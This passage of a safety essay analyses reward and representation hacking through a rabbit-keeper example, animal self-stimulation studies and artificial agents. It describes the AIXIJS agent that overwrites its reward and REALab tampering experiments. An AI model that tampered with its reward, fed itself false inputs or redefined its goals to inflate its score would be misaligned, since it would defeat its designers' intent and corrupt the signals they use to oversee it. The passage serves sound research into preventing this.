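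Turner's definition suggests testing an agent by making it choose between its task and its reward. In December 2025 he set a threshold of choosing reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also required the agent to try to influence the reward signal itself. A single result wouldn't distinguish Byrnes's view from Herd's. To do that, an experimenter would have to improve the agent's forecasts without letting it experience the hack, and see whether its choice changed.

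## How an agent can satisfy its goals by changing its representations

An agent with no interest in its reward signal can still cheat, because it never compares its goals with the world itself. It compares them with its own picture of the world. The rabbit keeper's score has the form

V(φ(h))

Here h is everything the keeper has observed, φ (phi) is the process that turns those observations into concepts such as "ten rabbits, all fed", and V is the value the keeper places on those concepts. Motivation hacking changes V, whereas representation hacking leaves V unchanged and changes the concepts it is applied to.

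Herd and colleagues use the term for at least three different tricks:

| Trick | What it changes | What the keeper does |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding the senses false data | New entries in h | Plays a film of rabbits eating to a camera |
| Redrawing a category | φ | Counts simulated rabbits as rabbits |
| Steering attention or reasoning | Which true observations enter h, and which of them φ takes into account | Visits only the hutches where it expects good news |

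They differ in whether the agent has to deceive itself and whether it would reject the trick if it judged plans by its current goals.

### Feeding the senses false data

The delusion box that Ring and Orseau imagined in 2011 is a general version of the film. At each step the agent sends out a small program along with its ordinary action. The box runs that program on the output of the real environment, and the agent observes only the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring.

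Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with the box:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it would make the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, which arrives as part of each observation | The maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, which it recognises from its observations, as soon as possible | The shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
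| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible explanations of its world that it rules out | Nothing for long, because it prefers real observations |

The reward seeker starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If honest behaviour earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent will switch by the time it thinks the box is 67 per cent likely to exist. This threshold is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that honest behaviour would earn full reward in a world without a box.

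The goal seeker needs far less confidence that the box exists before it will use it. Suppose the keeper's goal is to *see* a barn full of fed rabbits, which takes 10 steps of real work or 3 steps of observations invented by the box. In the model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so the real work is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the box, if it exists, is worth 2⁻³. The keeper will use the box once it thinks the chance that it exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent.

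The knowledge seeker abstains because it gains only from observations that could have turned out otherwise. It wrote the box's program, so it can't learn anything from the output about the surroundings beyond the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for an AGI. But this design avoids the problem largely by giving up the original goal, since a knowledge-seeking keeper would feed its rabbits only while it learned something from feeding them.

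None of these agents has to believe anything false. The reward seeker can fake its reward and leave its other observations intact. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer observe their environment, but they know they are doing this.

An agent that blocks its own view to get reward also makes it harder to find its way, which can discourage the trick. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a lens, and it gets the most reward by covering all four squares and then going to the goal area. Losing sight of its surroundings no longer discourages the agent if the reward function has a separate camera, as in the rabbit keeper's case, where a screen in front of the trough camera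 doesn't stop the keeper from seeing where it is going.

Judging plans by present goals prevents the trick only if those goals are about the rabbits themselves, rather than about what the agent observes, as the goal seeker's are. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make this difference explicit by passing the true reward through a "self-delusion function" before the agent receives it. While the film is running, the true reward is 0 and the function changes it to 10. An agent that maximises reward therefore scores the plan at 10, while one that scores the predicted state of the world gives it 0.

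An agent with a model-based utility function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, calculates utility from its own model of the world, so the model has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down the risk of an inaccurate model, because an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about models that are bad in general, but it is less reassuring if the agent's model is accurate almost everywhere and wrong only where the error raises the utility it calculates.

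### A thousand simulated rabbits

Suppose the keeper can either look after 10 real rabbits or, for the same effort, run 1,000 simulated ones. Each real rabbit scores 1, for a total of 10. If each simulated rabbit scores w under the keeper's concept of "rabbit", the simulations score 1,000w in total, which is more than 10 whenever w is above 0.01.

So the keeper can value a simulated rabbit at a fiftieth of a real one and still choose the simulations. More efficient computing makes this worse. If the same effort produced a million simulated rabbits, the keeper would choose them at any w above 0.00001. A yes-or-no concept of a rabbit would help at first, because a simulation that only slightly resembled a rabbit wouldn't count at all. But the keeper could improve the simulation until it just qualified, and each simulated rabbit would then count as much as a real one.

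A keeper that learns its values by association is unlikely to start with w at 0. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* explains that a learned value function scores a new idea by matching pieces of it to old ideas already tested against reward. Suppose that ten features of real rabbits, such as long ears, fur, warmth and an appetite for hay, have each acquired a value of 0.1. A simulation that shares only four of them scores 0.4, and a thousand such simulations score 400. The keeper has had no chance to learn which features matter, because real rabbits have always had all ten. Herd and colleagues expect value to spread to simulations in this way, because designers can make them arbitrarily similar to the real thing along most dimensions.

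The spread may not last, though. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward. If the keeper's reward function gives no reward for simulations, and the keeper corrects its score by half the error after each session, the score falls from 400 to 200, then 100, and drops below 10 after the sixth session. The keeper then goes back to its rabbits. This gives some protection, but the correction could come too late if the keeper has already given the rabbits away to make room for a computer.

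There is also a reason designers might not want this protection. In Byrnes's example, the genome can build a reward function that responds to the sight of a large spider, but not directly to the knowledge that one is nearby and out of view. If a thought's resemblance to seeing the spider affected only learned values, a person would eventually learn that closing their eyes solved the problem. Byrnes proposes that brains avoid this by letting the reward itself respond to similar thoughts, so that merely believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant every time.

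A keeper meant to care about rabbits in distant fields may need something similar. But a reward that responds to the thought of a distant rabbit could also respond to a simulated one. The simulation would then bring real reward, and w would never fall. Byrnes describes concern for the suffering of teddy bears as this kind of false positive in human sympathy. The leak therefore fades if only the agent's learned values generalise, but may persist if the reward does too.

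### Changing what counts

So far the keeper has only used the concept it already had. It could also redraw the concept on purpose. Suppose that w is 0, and the keeper considers editing φ so that a simulated rabbit counts as a full rabbit. It can score the resulting future in two ways:

score by today's concept = V(φ_today(future)) = 0

score by tomorrow's concept = V(φ_tomorrow(future)) = 1,000

A keeper that judges plans by both its present goals and its present concepts refuses the edit to its concept of a rabbit, because the edit would leave no real rabbits in its care. If it keeps the goal "look after rabbits" but lets its future self decide what a rabbit is, it accepts the edit.

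This check has no effect on the leak, because if w is already 0.4, the simulations satisfy the current concept and the keeper doesn't need to edit anything. The keeper doesn't have to deceive itself in either case. It can know that the animals are software, because the trick changes which facts count without changing its beliefs about them.

An agent can also redraw a category to exclude the cases that don't meet its goal. Suppose the keeper wants a high proportion of its rabbits to be fed, and 6 out of 10 are. If it stops counting the 4 hungry ones as "my rabbits", the proportion rises from 60 to 100 per cent. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that brains are prone to this because liking is one of the features they use to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is liable to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. When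 this happens automatically, it is drift rather than hacking, and it is harder to prevent by checking the agent's plans because the agent never plans it.

### Steering attention and reasoning

The keeper can also mislead itself using only true observations. Suppose it has ten hutches with one rabbit in each, and expects the rabbits in the three at the north end to be hungry. It visits the other seven, sees that those rabbits are fed, and concludes that the rabbits are doing well.

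According to Byrnes, wishful thinking is limited because a brain-like world model learns by predicting sensory input, and reward doesn't train it directly. A person who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however much they want it to be full. But reward does influence where a person looks, what they read and whom they talk to, and those choices determine what the world model learns from. In Byrnes's example, someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent searches for news about violent socialists, reads the top 50 stories, and avoids thinking too hard about what they are doing. Their world model then learns from those stories that socialists are violent.

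That last precaution makes this trick different from the film. The keeper needs at least some self-deception, because it has to ignore how it chose the hutches. Otherwise it would realise that it can't conclude anything about the other three rabbits from the seven fed ones.

The same influence can affect reasoning. Byrnes imagines someone working out how to open a coconut. They keep the pleasant thought of an open coconut in mind, which makes each intermediate thought a little more pleasant and keeps them going. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep an unpleasant thought in mind, so they tend to stop early. Similarly, a keeper might search at length for reasons the rabbits could be fine, but only briefly for reasons they could be ill. It could reach a false conclusion even though each step looked reasonable.

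If the keeper considered "skip the north hutches" as a plan, it would reject the plan based on its present goals, because three rabbits would go hungry. But an agent rarely needs such a plan to satisfy its goals by changing its representations. The change happens through many small choices about what to look at and think about next, which a brain-like agent mostly makes without forecasting their effects.

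Quick feedback and involuntary attention both limit the damage. People seldom fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong, and Byrnes expects self-serving reasoning to do best where mistakes don't soon hurt the person making them. A keeper that lost reward soon after a rabbit went hungry would have a similar incentive to check. Byrnes also thinks some attention is involuntary. An itch or a strong worry holds a person's attention even when they would rather think about something else. A copy of the brain that left out this mechanism might be better than people at ignoring bad news.

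### Do video games and Buddhism count?

Herd and colleagues offer the popularity of video games as "at least weak evidence" that people are interested in representation hacking. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that people invent realistic virtual reality partly to fool their own reward functions. But players know they are playing, and few of them wanted to do the real thing and settled for a simulation. If someone plays for the challenge or the company, the game may provide what they wanted. It would be closer to hacking if a person who wanted friends spent years with simulated ones because they were easier to please. Games do show that a likeness can be rewarding to someone who knows it is only a likeness. This is better evidence that value leaks to simulations than that people hack their representations.

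Buddhism is a poor example of representation hacking, if hacking is a kind of cheating. Buddhism involves deliberate reinterpretation, but a person who learns not to mind an insult doesn't come to believe that they received a compliment, so no unmet goal falsely appears to be met. A reader's comment on *valence series 1 introduction* describes the Buddhist idea of *vedana*, the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality that untrained perception takes to be part of an object. If training helps people notice that the quality isn't in the object, it corrects a mistake in φ. The comment is slim evidence about a large tradition, however.

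### Is anyone being cheated?

If the keeper truly values simulated rabbits, one could object that it isn't cheating at all. It wants simulated rabbits and it gets them.

The objection succeeds when the keeper already valued simulations before it acted. A keeper with w at 0.4 that builds a thousand simulations has acted on its goals without holding a false belief or editing a concept. Its designers are still disappointed, but the fault lies in what it learned to value. Herd and colleagues' example of an agent that simulates bunnies to save itself trouble may be such a case, even though they define representation hacking as a *deliberate* change to representations.

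This defence fails if the keeper gave simulations no value and then changed its concept of a rabbit so that they would count. The keeper is content afterwards, but it has abandoned the goal it had when it made the change, which was to look after real rabbits. Its contentment does not justify the change any more than high reward justifies motivation hacking.

### Hacking and honest changes of mind

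Designers can't forbid an agent to change its concepts, because any agent that learns will find that some of them were wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) used the goal of making diamonds as a test case in *Diamond maximizer* because physics seems to define diamond precisely. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* shows how even this goal can stop referring to diamonds when the agent's concepts change.

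In the entry's example, the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's world model represents every carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects that bond with four others. Then the agent learns about protons and neutrons and finds that the world contains no basic carbon atoms. The sensible response is to count nuclei with six protons instead. The entry calls this "rebinding" and says nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for doing it in general.

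Refusing to rebind would be worse. An agent that could only believe in worlds made of indivisible atoms would have to explain the evidence for nuclei in terms of such atoms. It might conclude that it was observing a simulation run on an enormous computer made of them, and try to make diamonds in the world outside. Yet an agent that scores the future with its present concepts may have a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may want to preserve the model that produces them, unless its reward function changes to match the new model. Scoring the future with present concepts stops the keeper from redefining "rabbit", but could therefore also discourage it from learning zoology.

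A discovery made some change necessary, and the six-proton rule still counts all the old diamonds. If the agent instead decided that glass counts as diamond because glass is easier to make, it would be adding something it had always known wasn't diamond, with no discovery to prompt the change.

Carbon-14 is a harder case because the old concept didn't specify whether it should count as carbon. It bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. An honest revision can therefore involve a choice about values, so asking whether the facts required the change isn't enough.

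A better test is whether the agent would have drawn the same line if that had made its goal harder to achieve. Suppose the keeper studies hares and decides that they count as rabbits. If it is honest, it will also feed them in a hard winter, when they are an extra burden. If it counts them only in summer, when they are fat, it is changing its concept of a rabbit to raise its score.

Everitt and Hutter offer a more formal test. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely a person thinks it is that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes fails this test, because the person can predict which way their belief will move. Everitt and Hutter apply the test to an agent's beliefs about what its designers want, but it also applies to the keeper's beliefs about its rabbits. Before setting out,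 the keeper thinks that 7 of its 10 rabbits have eaten, and it can predict that its chosen route will leave it believing that all 10 have. If it picked hutches at random, it couldn't predict whether its estimate would rise or fall. An agent that is 50 per cent sure that carbon-14 counts and reads only the arguments in favour also fails the test.

The test doesn't detect plain avoidance. A keeper can stay in the barn and think about something else, so that the three hungry rabbits never come to mind. It still believes that seven rabbits have eaten, so its beliefs haven't moved in a predictable direction.

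A revision can be unsafe even when it is honest and the agent isn't trying to make its goals easier to reach. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind. When it maps its old values onto its new picture of the world, it no longer values human lives above rocks.

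## What animals and people do when they can stimulate their own reward

Brains are the only working examples of the design that a neuromorphic agent would copy, and experimenters have let animals control their own reward since the 1950s. The three views predict different results in these experiments. A learner that takes control of its reward should keep stimulating itself no matter what it has to give up. A learner that judges plans by its present goals should stop when stimulation interferes with those goals. If reward is only part of what a learner wants, it should give up some things for stimulation but not others, and individuals may differ.

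### Electrodes in rats

James Olds discovered the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was giving brief electric shocks to the brain of a rat in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last been shocked. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats press a lever to deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the test, which compared three hours with the current on to 30 minutes with it off. A rat counted as responding in any 30-second interval in which it pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds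 & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported much higher rates at other sites. Rats with no reward pressed the pedal about five times an hour once they were used to the box. Rats with an electrode in the best part of the midbrain pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

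To measure how much the rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds made them cross an electrified grid to reach it and gradually increased the shock to their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food. Other rats had to run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. The first run came before any stimulation that day, so the rats had learned where the reward was and went to get it, rather than just responding to an urge left over from the last stimulation.

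The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not satiate in this way. "Reward" in these experiments therefore covers several kinds of stimulation, only some of which produced the insatiable behaviour people usually associate with wireheading.

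### Stimulation or food

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats had no other access to food. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes generally ate enough to live.

This is weaker support than it seems for the view that reward learners seize their reward, because a rat that maximised its future reward would have eaten to stay alive and keep pressing the lever. Suppose that 10 minutes of eating a day would keep a rat alive for a year, and that it would otherwise die in two weeks. Eating would give it about 304 hours of stimulation instead of 14. Herd and colleagues' careful hacker, which preserves itself so that it can go on collecting reward, would eat. The starving rats behaved more like agents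 that act on stored values or look only a short way ahead.

Optogenetics, a more precise method, gives similar results. Researchers make selected nerve cells sensitive to light and then switch them on with a laser. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found that mice learned to press a lever for stimulation of dopamine neurons alone. Pressing for food declines as an animal becomes full, but pressing for stimulation showed no such decline. Direct stimulation seems to bypass whatever normally reduces the reward.

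However, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) found in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* that mice quickly pressed less when pressing no longer brought stimulation. At least for lever pressing, this fits an explanation based on prediction errors better than Herd and colleagues' stronger claim that the means to a reward become rewarding in themselves.

### People with electrodes

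The few human cases come from patients whose illness and treatment may have affected what they did. Charles Moan and Robert Heath reported in 1972 that a 24-year-old man pressed a button to stimulate his brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. The experiment was part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation, which makes it ethically indefensible and hard to interpret.

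In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but then demanded it back.

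That is close to motivation hacking, because she deliberately modified the machine that delivered her reward. It also shows that one person can be driven by both her present goals and a desire for reward. She asked her family for help to protect her other goals, and she could foresee that she wouldn't protect them later. One patient can't show how common this conflict would be, but neither of the two simpler views predicts it.

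### Mice that accept a shock

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested how much mice would endure to stimulate dopamine neurons in their ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area that addictive drugs also affect. For 12 days, each mouse could press a lever for up to 80 laser stimulations in two hours. Soon the mice were using all 80 within an hour. After three more days of ordinary sessions, the researchers added a mild foot shock to every third stimulation, preceded by a warning cue.

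By the end of four sessions with shocks, the mice had split into two groups. The researchers classed a mouse as resistant if its stimulations fell by less than 20 per cent and as sensitive if they fell by more than 80 per cent. They ran similar tests with cocaine and with sugar water.

| What the lever delivered | Mice | Continued despite the shock | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neuron stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
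| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The comparison with sugar is weaker than it looks, because Pascoli and colleagues chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar. The mice in that test also had as much food as they wanted, so they didn't need the sugar. The difference between stimulation and cocaine is more striking. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug, since drugs also act on other systems in the brain.

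The split among the mice is harder to explain by the strength of the reward. Resistant and sensitive mice received the same number of stimulations during training, worked about equally hard for them when each one took more presses to earn, and were equally sensitive to pain in a separate test. Resistant mice did come to press more often in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, which was the only difference the researchers found in training. That behaviour developed over the sessions, so resistance might not be entirely innate.

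The researchers could also change which group a mouse belonged to by using a drug to quieten the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They tested 16 new mice, and 5 continued despite the shock while on the drug. When the researchers repeated the test without the drug, 14 continued. The reward signal was the same in both tests, so stopping depended on something else as well.

Later experiments also found a split, but the proportions varied. In a larger study, 60 per cent of mice continued, according to the University of Geneva's *Drugs of abuse* (2018). With cocaine, 8 of 35 mice continued despite punishment in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, which is again 23 per cent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* and found that between 30 and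 50 per cent of mice continued despite the shock. Quietening the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect threats, raised the number that continued from 6 to 16 out of 20, and activating it reduced the number from 12 to 7 out of 24. Neither change affected how much the mice worked for the laser when there was no shock.

So two mice can want stimulation equally and still respond differently to the harm that comes with it. A rabbit keeper's choice would likewise depend only partly on the value of a hacked signal. Its designers would also need to know how strongly it registers the harm the hack does.

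Researchers disagree about whether the resistant animals are choosing. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts mouse results suggesting that the cortex becomes more active in controlling behaviour with human and animal evidence that addicts act largely from habit and lose control of what they do. If habit is the better explanation, the resistant mice are weak evidence about an agent that weighs a hack against its other plans.

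### Redish's prediction error

Neuroscientists have also modelled drug use with the learning rule that the rabbit keeper uses. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews the hypothesis that dopamine neurons carry the prediction error. If they do, a drug that releases dopamine makes the brain behave as if things had gone better than predicted, even when the drug's effect was fully expected.

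David Redish turned this idea into a model of addiction in 2004. In his model, a drug adds an amount D to the error, and the error can never fall below D:

error = the larger of (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D) and D

Without the second part, the drug would only add D to the sum on the left, and the value of taking it would rise until it cancelled the addition, as it would for a larger meal. Suppose that r and V(next) are 0, D is 1, and the agent corrects its value by 0.1 times the error. With simple addition, the value would approach 1 and stay there. With Redish's rule, it rises by at least 0.1 on every trial, so it reaches at least 10 after 100 trials and at least 100 after 1,000. The drug eventually becomes more attractive than any fixed reward.

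In the model, learning would undo an edit to a stored value, but not some changes to the learning rule. If the keeper changed the rule so that standing idle always produced a positive error, learning would keep raising the value of standing idle forever.

In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested Redish's proposal that cocaine always produces a positive prediction error. They used an effect called blocking. When one cue already predicts a reward well, the reward produces no error, so a second cue added later gains no value. If cocaine always produced a positive error, the second cue would gain value anyway. Panlilio and colleagues trained rats with one cue that accompanied cocaine, then added another. The first cue blocked learning about the second, so cocaine apparently didn't always produce a positive error.

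But stimulating dopamine neurons directly can prevent blocking. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a light. Normally the rats would have learned little about the light, but they did learn about it when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. This supports the idea that extra dopamine acts as a prediction error, while Panlilio's result counts against the claim that cocaine produces a full prediction error every time.

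A constant D has other problems. NeuWrite West's *Ask a Neuroscientist* points out that in rats with access to cocaine, a falling dopamine signal predicts that they will take more. Redish's model also does not easily explain Pascoli's sensitive mice. A mouse could receive up to 1,080 stimulations before the first shock. With a step of 0.1 and a D of 1, each would have added at least 0.1 to the lever's value, so mice with similar histories should have become similarly hard to deter. To account for the sensitive mice, the model would need D or the effect of the shock to vary greatly between mice.

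In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to extend the model to artificial learners. Their agent played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. In the most tempting version, a "drug" fruit gave a reward of 120 but made the snake eight cells longer, so it ran out of room sooner.

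Agents that trained with the drug scored worse than agents whose drug fruit had no effect. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the researchers acknowledge that this difference wasn't significant. The drug is just a larger ordinary reward, which the agent can learn to predict, so the experiment has nothing equivalent to Redish's D. This version also doesn't meet the paper's mathematical condition for addiction, although the paper says it does. The condition requires (k − 1) ÷ γ to exceed the number of cells the snake can still fill, where k is the drug's reward relative to a seed's. With k at 6 and γ at 0.9, the left side is about 5.6, while an 8 × 8 board with a snake of four cells has 60 left. Addiction could still occur, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the poor scores may simply reflect a harder game that the agents hadn't finished learning.

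### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting* a reward, which makes an animal pursue it, from *liking* it, which is the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but experiments can separate them.

Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine won't seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still show normal liking when sugar reaches their tongues. Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons run faster towards a sweet reward, but their facial reactions don't show that they like it more. These reactions are indirect evidence of pleasure, and a sceptic could call them reflexes, but they show that dopamine affects pursuit without changing every response to a reward.

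So "maximising pleasure" poorly describes what the self-stimulating animals do. Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018), in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, found that mice intensely sought stimulation of one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. This shows that the stimulation made the mice want more, but not whether they enjoyed it. Berridge has also questioned whether the stimulation was enjoyable for some of Heath's patients, whose urge to press again was clearer than any pleasure they reported.

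Herd and colleagues' ecstasy implant gives its owner pleasure and makes the owner want to keep it. A real hack could do only one of these. If a brain-like agent raised the signal that trains its values, it might become desperate to continue without gaining anything that corresponds to pleasure. If it raised only whatever corresponds to liking, it might have no strong urge to repeat the hack. A prediction that such an agent will maximise its reward therefore has to specify whether "reward" means the training signal or whatever corresponds to liking.

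### Refusing the experience machine

People, unlike animals, can consider a hack before they have tried it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give someone any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse it. Surveys support his prediction. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84 per cent of the students he asked would choose reality. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, fewer than a third of participants said they would use the machine, although about half said they would take a pill with similar effects.

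The important question for the dispute about hacking is why people refuse to enter the machine. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the offer by telling participants that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners, 87 per cent stayed, and when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco, half still did.

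Most people should have left in every version if they cared above all about reality, and far more should have left for Monaco if they cared only about good experiences. De Brigard suggested that people prefer the life they already have. That preference is a bias when the question is what makes a life good, but it is roughly what we would expect from people who judge plans by their present goals. People are attached to the friends and work they know, and they would lose these by leaving the machine just as surely as by entering it.

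The percentages are not very reliable. De Brigard's participants were small groups of students, and his prison version tests fear of prison as much as love of pleasure. Weijers found that some participants gave reasons the scenario was supposed to rule out, such as the chance that the machine would break down. When he asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had no attachment to either life, the answers split almost evenly. Participants in all these studies were also predicting a choice they will never face, and someone who refused might still accept after trying the machine.

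Most people seem to refuse the machine when they clearly understand what it does. Their refusal is evidence about representation hacking as well as motivation hacking, because the machine feeds false experiences to a brain whose values may not change.

### Taking good news more seriously than bad

People may be less careful about what they come to believe. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked volunteers to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as illness or theft. They then told the volunteers how common each misfortune was and asked for a second estimate. The volunteers changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

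This resembles the rabbit keeper's one-sided reasoning about whether its rabbits are ill. Everyone saw the same kinds of facts, so the bias would be in how people used the evidence rather than in which evidence they looked for.

Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can find optimism where there is none. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average risk of a disease is 30 per cent and that her own is 10 per cent. She then learns that the average is 20 per cent. This is good news, so she should lower her estimate of her own risk. But the original method compares the 20 with her own 10 and counts it as bad news, so lowering her estimate looks like optimism. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected for such problems. In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where the news was neither good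 nor bad, which suggests that the method itself produces at least some of the effect.

Even if the bias is real, it is drift rather than hacking unless people produce it on purpose.

### How close these cases are to a planned hack

No result decides between the three views, but some fit one view better than the others.

| Result | View it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rats starve while stimulating themselves | A reward learner seizes its reward | Eating would have earned them more stimulation |
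| A patient tampers with her stimulator and asks her family to take it away | Brains want reward only in part | It is one case |
| Some mice accept shocks for stimulation and others stop | Brains want reward only in part | A stronger or weaker shock might have produced one group |
| A first cue blocks learning about a second, even with cocaine | Brains want reward only in part | The cues were simple signals, not a concept of reward |
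| Most people refuse the experience machine | Present goals prevent the hack | The choice is imaginary, and familiarity affects it |
| People accept good news more readily than bad | None of the three, since it concerns beliefs | The method may create the effect |

In the animal experiments, a surgeon or an experimenter built the device, and the animal first pressed the lever by chance. Unlike an agent carrying out the hack that worries AI researchers, the animal never had to discover that its reward could be altered, want to alter it, and then work towards doing so. The experiments therefore show what can happen after a brain has experienced a hack, by which point the hack should have become attractive on every view except the one based on present goals. They provide little evidence about whether a brain with other goals would try to alter its reward in the first place.

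The animals also couldn't improve on the device. A rat can't make its electrode permanent, arrange for someone to feed it, or remove the part of its brain that registers a foot shock. An artificial agent that could edit itself might do all three, so the mice that stopped when they were punished give only limited reassurance that such an agent would stop. But the agent could also predict how the hack would affect its other goals, which a rat can't do.

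Drugs come closer to a planned hack, because people usually hear about them before taking them, as Byrnes's indifference to cocaine illustrates. People can foresee the pleasure and arrange a supply, and Herd and colleagues observe that most of them still don't put drugs above all their other goals. But they can also foresee the hangovers, the cost and the health risks. They could be holding back because they care about other things or because they know the drawbacks outweigh the pleasure, and a self-editing agent might be able to remove the second reason.

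## What artificial agents do when they can reach their own reward

Researchers can place an artificial agent's reward within its reach and record everything it does next. Some of the agents they have studied altered the reward signal, some altered their own inputs, and some only fooled a program that scored their work from outside. Fooling the program raises the score, but it raises the agent's reward only during training, when the score becomes the reward.

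### A tile and a pair of blocks

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small approximations of AIXI, the ideal reward learner, that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives out reward. Another tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number the program can handle reliably. The agent plans only six steps ahead, so at first it looks for the dispenser. Once the sensor tile is within six steps, the agent goes straight to it. Every action then brings the same reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

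This agent overwrote its reward signal. It headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its world model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration confirms that a reward-maximising planner uses a hack that is already in its world model, but the agent didn't have to discover the hack.

DeepMind's *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where the reward is part of the agent's surroundings and has no protected channel. Two blocks store the reward as the distance between them, and the agent can push or throw them like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the reward for one step, while moving the other corrupts it for every later step.

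In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a door was worth 10, but collecting it ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

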